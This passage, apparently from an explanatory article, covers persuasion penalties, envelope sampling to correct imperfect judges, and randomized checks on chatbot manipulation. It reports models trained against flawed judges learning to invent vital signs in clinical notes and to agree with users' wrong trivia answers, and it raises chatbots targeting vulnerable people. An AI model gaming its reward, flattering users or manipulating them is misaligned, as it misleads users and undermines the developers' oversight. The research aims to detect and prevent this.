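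Errors in the simulated user can make this worse. The models in the Reddit study responded too little to purely emotional replies and too much to those that combined emotion with reasoning and credibility, so a penalty based on such a model could penalise reasoned arguments too much and emotional pressure too little. Combining the penalty on excess shift with one for fabrication and coercion might help, because the developer could then use a smaller λ and so penalise honest arguments less.

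### Fresh human data

New data from people can correct the simulated user before the chatbot learns to exploit it, but it matters which replies people judge. In the earlier example, the simulated user underestimated a tactic that appeared in only one in 100 of the chatbot's replies, so a random sample of 20 would miss it about 82% of the time.

Dandapanthula and colleagues study this problem for language-model judges, which developers use as cheap stand-ins for human ratings. Their solution, envelope sampling, draws replies from a version of the model already optimised for the imperfect judge, with extra weight on rarer replies. The developer gets accurate ratings for this sample, corrects the judge and then trains the original model. They prove a bound on the loss from training with the corrected judge:

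loss ≤ (β/2) · coverage factor · variance of the judge's remaining error

The coverage factor is large when the sample rarely includes a reply that training could make common. Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case coverage factor, assuming that the original and corrected judges are both fairly close to the truth.

In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes and a judge scored their completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. Before training, 1.6% of notes had at least three invented vital signs. This rose to 19.8% after the researchers corrected the judge with eight ordinary notes and trained the model. When they instead corrected the judge with eight notes from envelope sampling, it was 1.0% after training. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the "accurate" ratings in place of doctors.

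A second experiment used a judge that rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. The model was originally wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 answers from envelope sampling brought it down to 2.1%.

The same approach could apply to a simulated user. A developer would first train a trial version of the app chatbot against the penalty, collect replies that appear harmless in the simulation, and test those on people. But measuring an excess shift requires two groups of people, whereas an expert can rate a clinical note by reading it. If the standard deviation were about 22 points, as in Shen and colleagues' study, measuring one reply's average excess with a standard error of 3 points would take about 108 people in each group, so testing eight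 replies would take more than 1,700. Testing tactics instead of individual replies would require fewer people, but could miss the particular wording that the chatbot had learned to exploit.

### Checks outside the training loop

After training, the developer still needs an experiment whose results don't feed into the reward. It could follow the design used by Akbulut and colleagues, who assigned people at random and measured both beliefs and actions. One group could talk to the chatbot trained with the penalty, another to the chatbot trained without it, and a third to a neutral version. With 400 people in each group, the standard error of a difference in average belief shift would be about 1.6 points, small enough to detect the rise from 8.1 to 13.6 in the earlier example.

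This check would probably miss a chatbot that targets the most vulnerable people. A group of 400 would include only about eight people from the most vulnerable 2%, too few to move the average much. To detect the targeting, the developer would have to recruit vulnerable people deliberately, which is hard to justify when the purpose is to find out whether the chatbot manipulates them. The check is also no longer independent if the developer keeps revising the chatbot until it passes, because the final version may pass partly by chance or because of features of that particular test.
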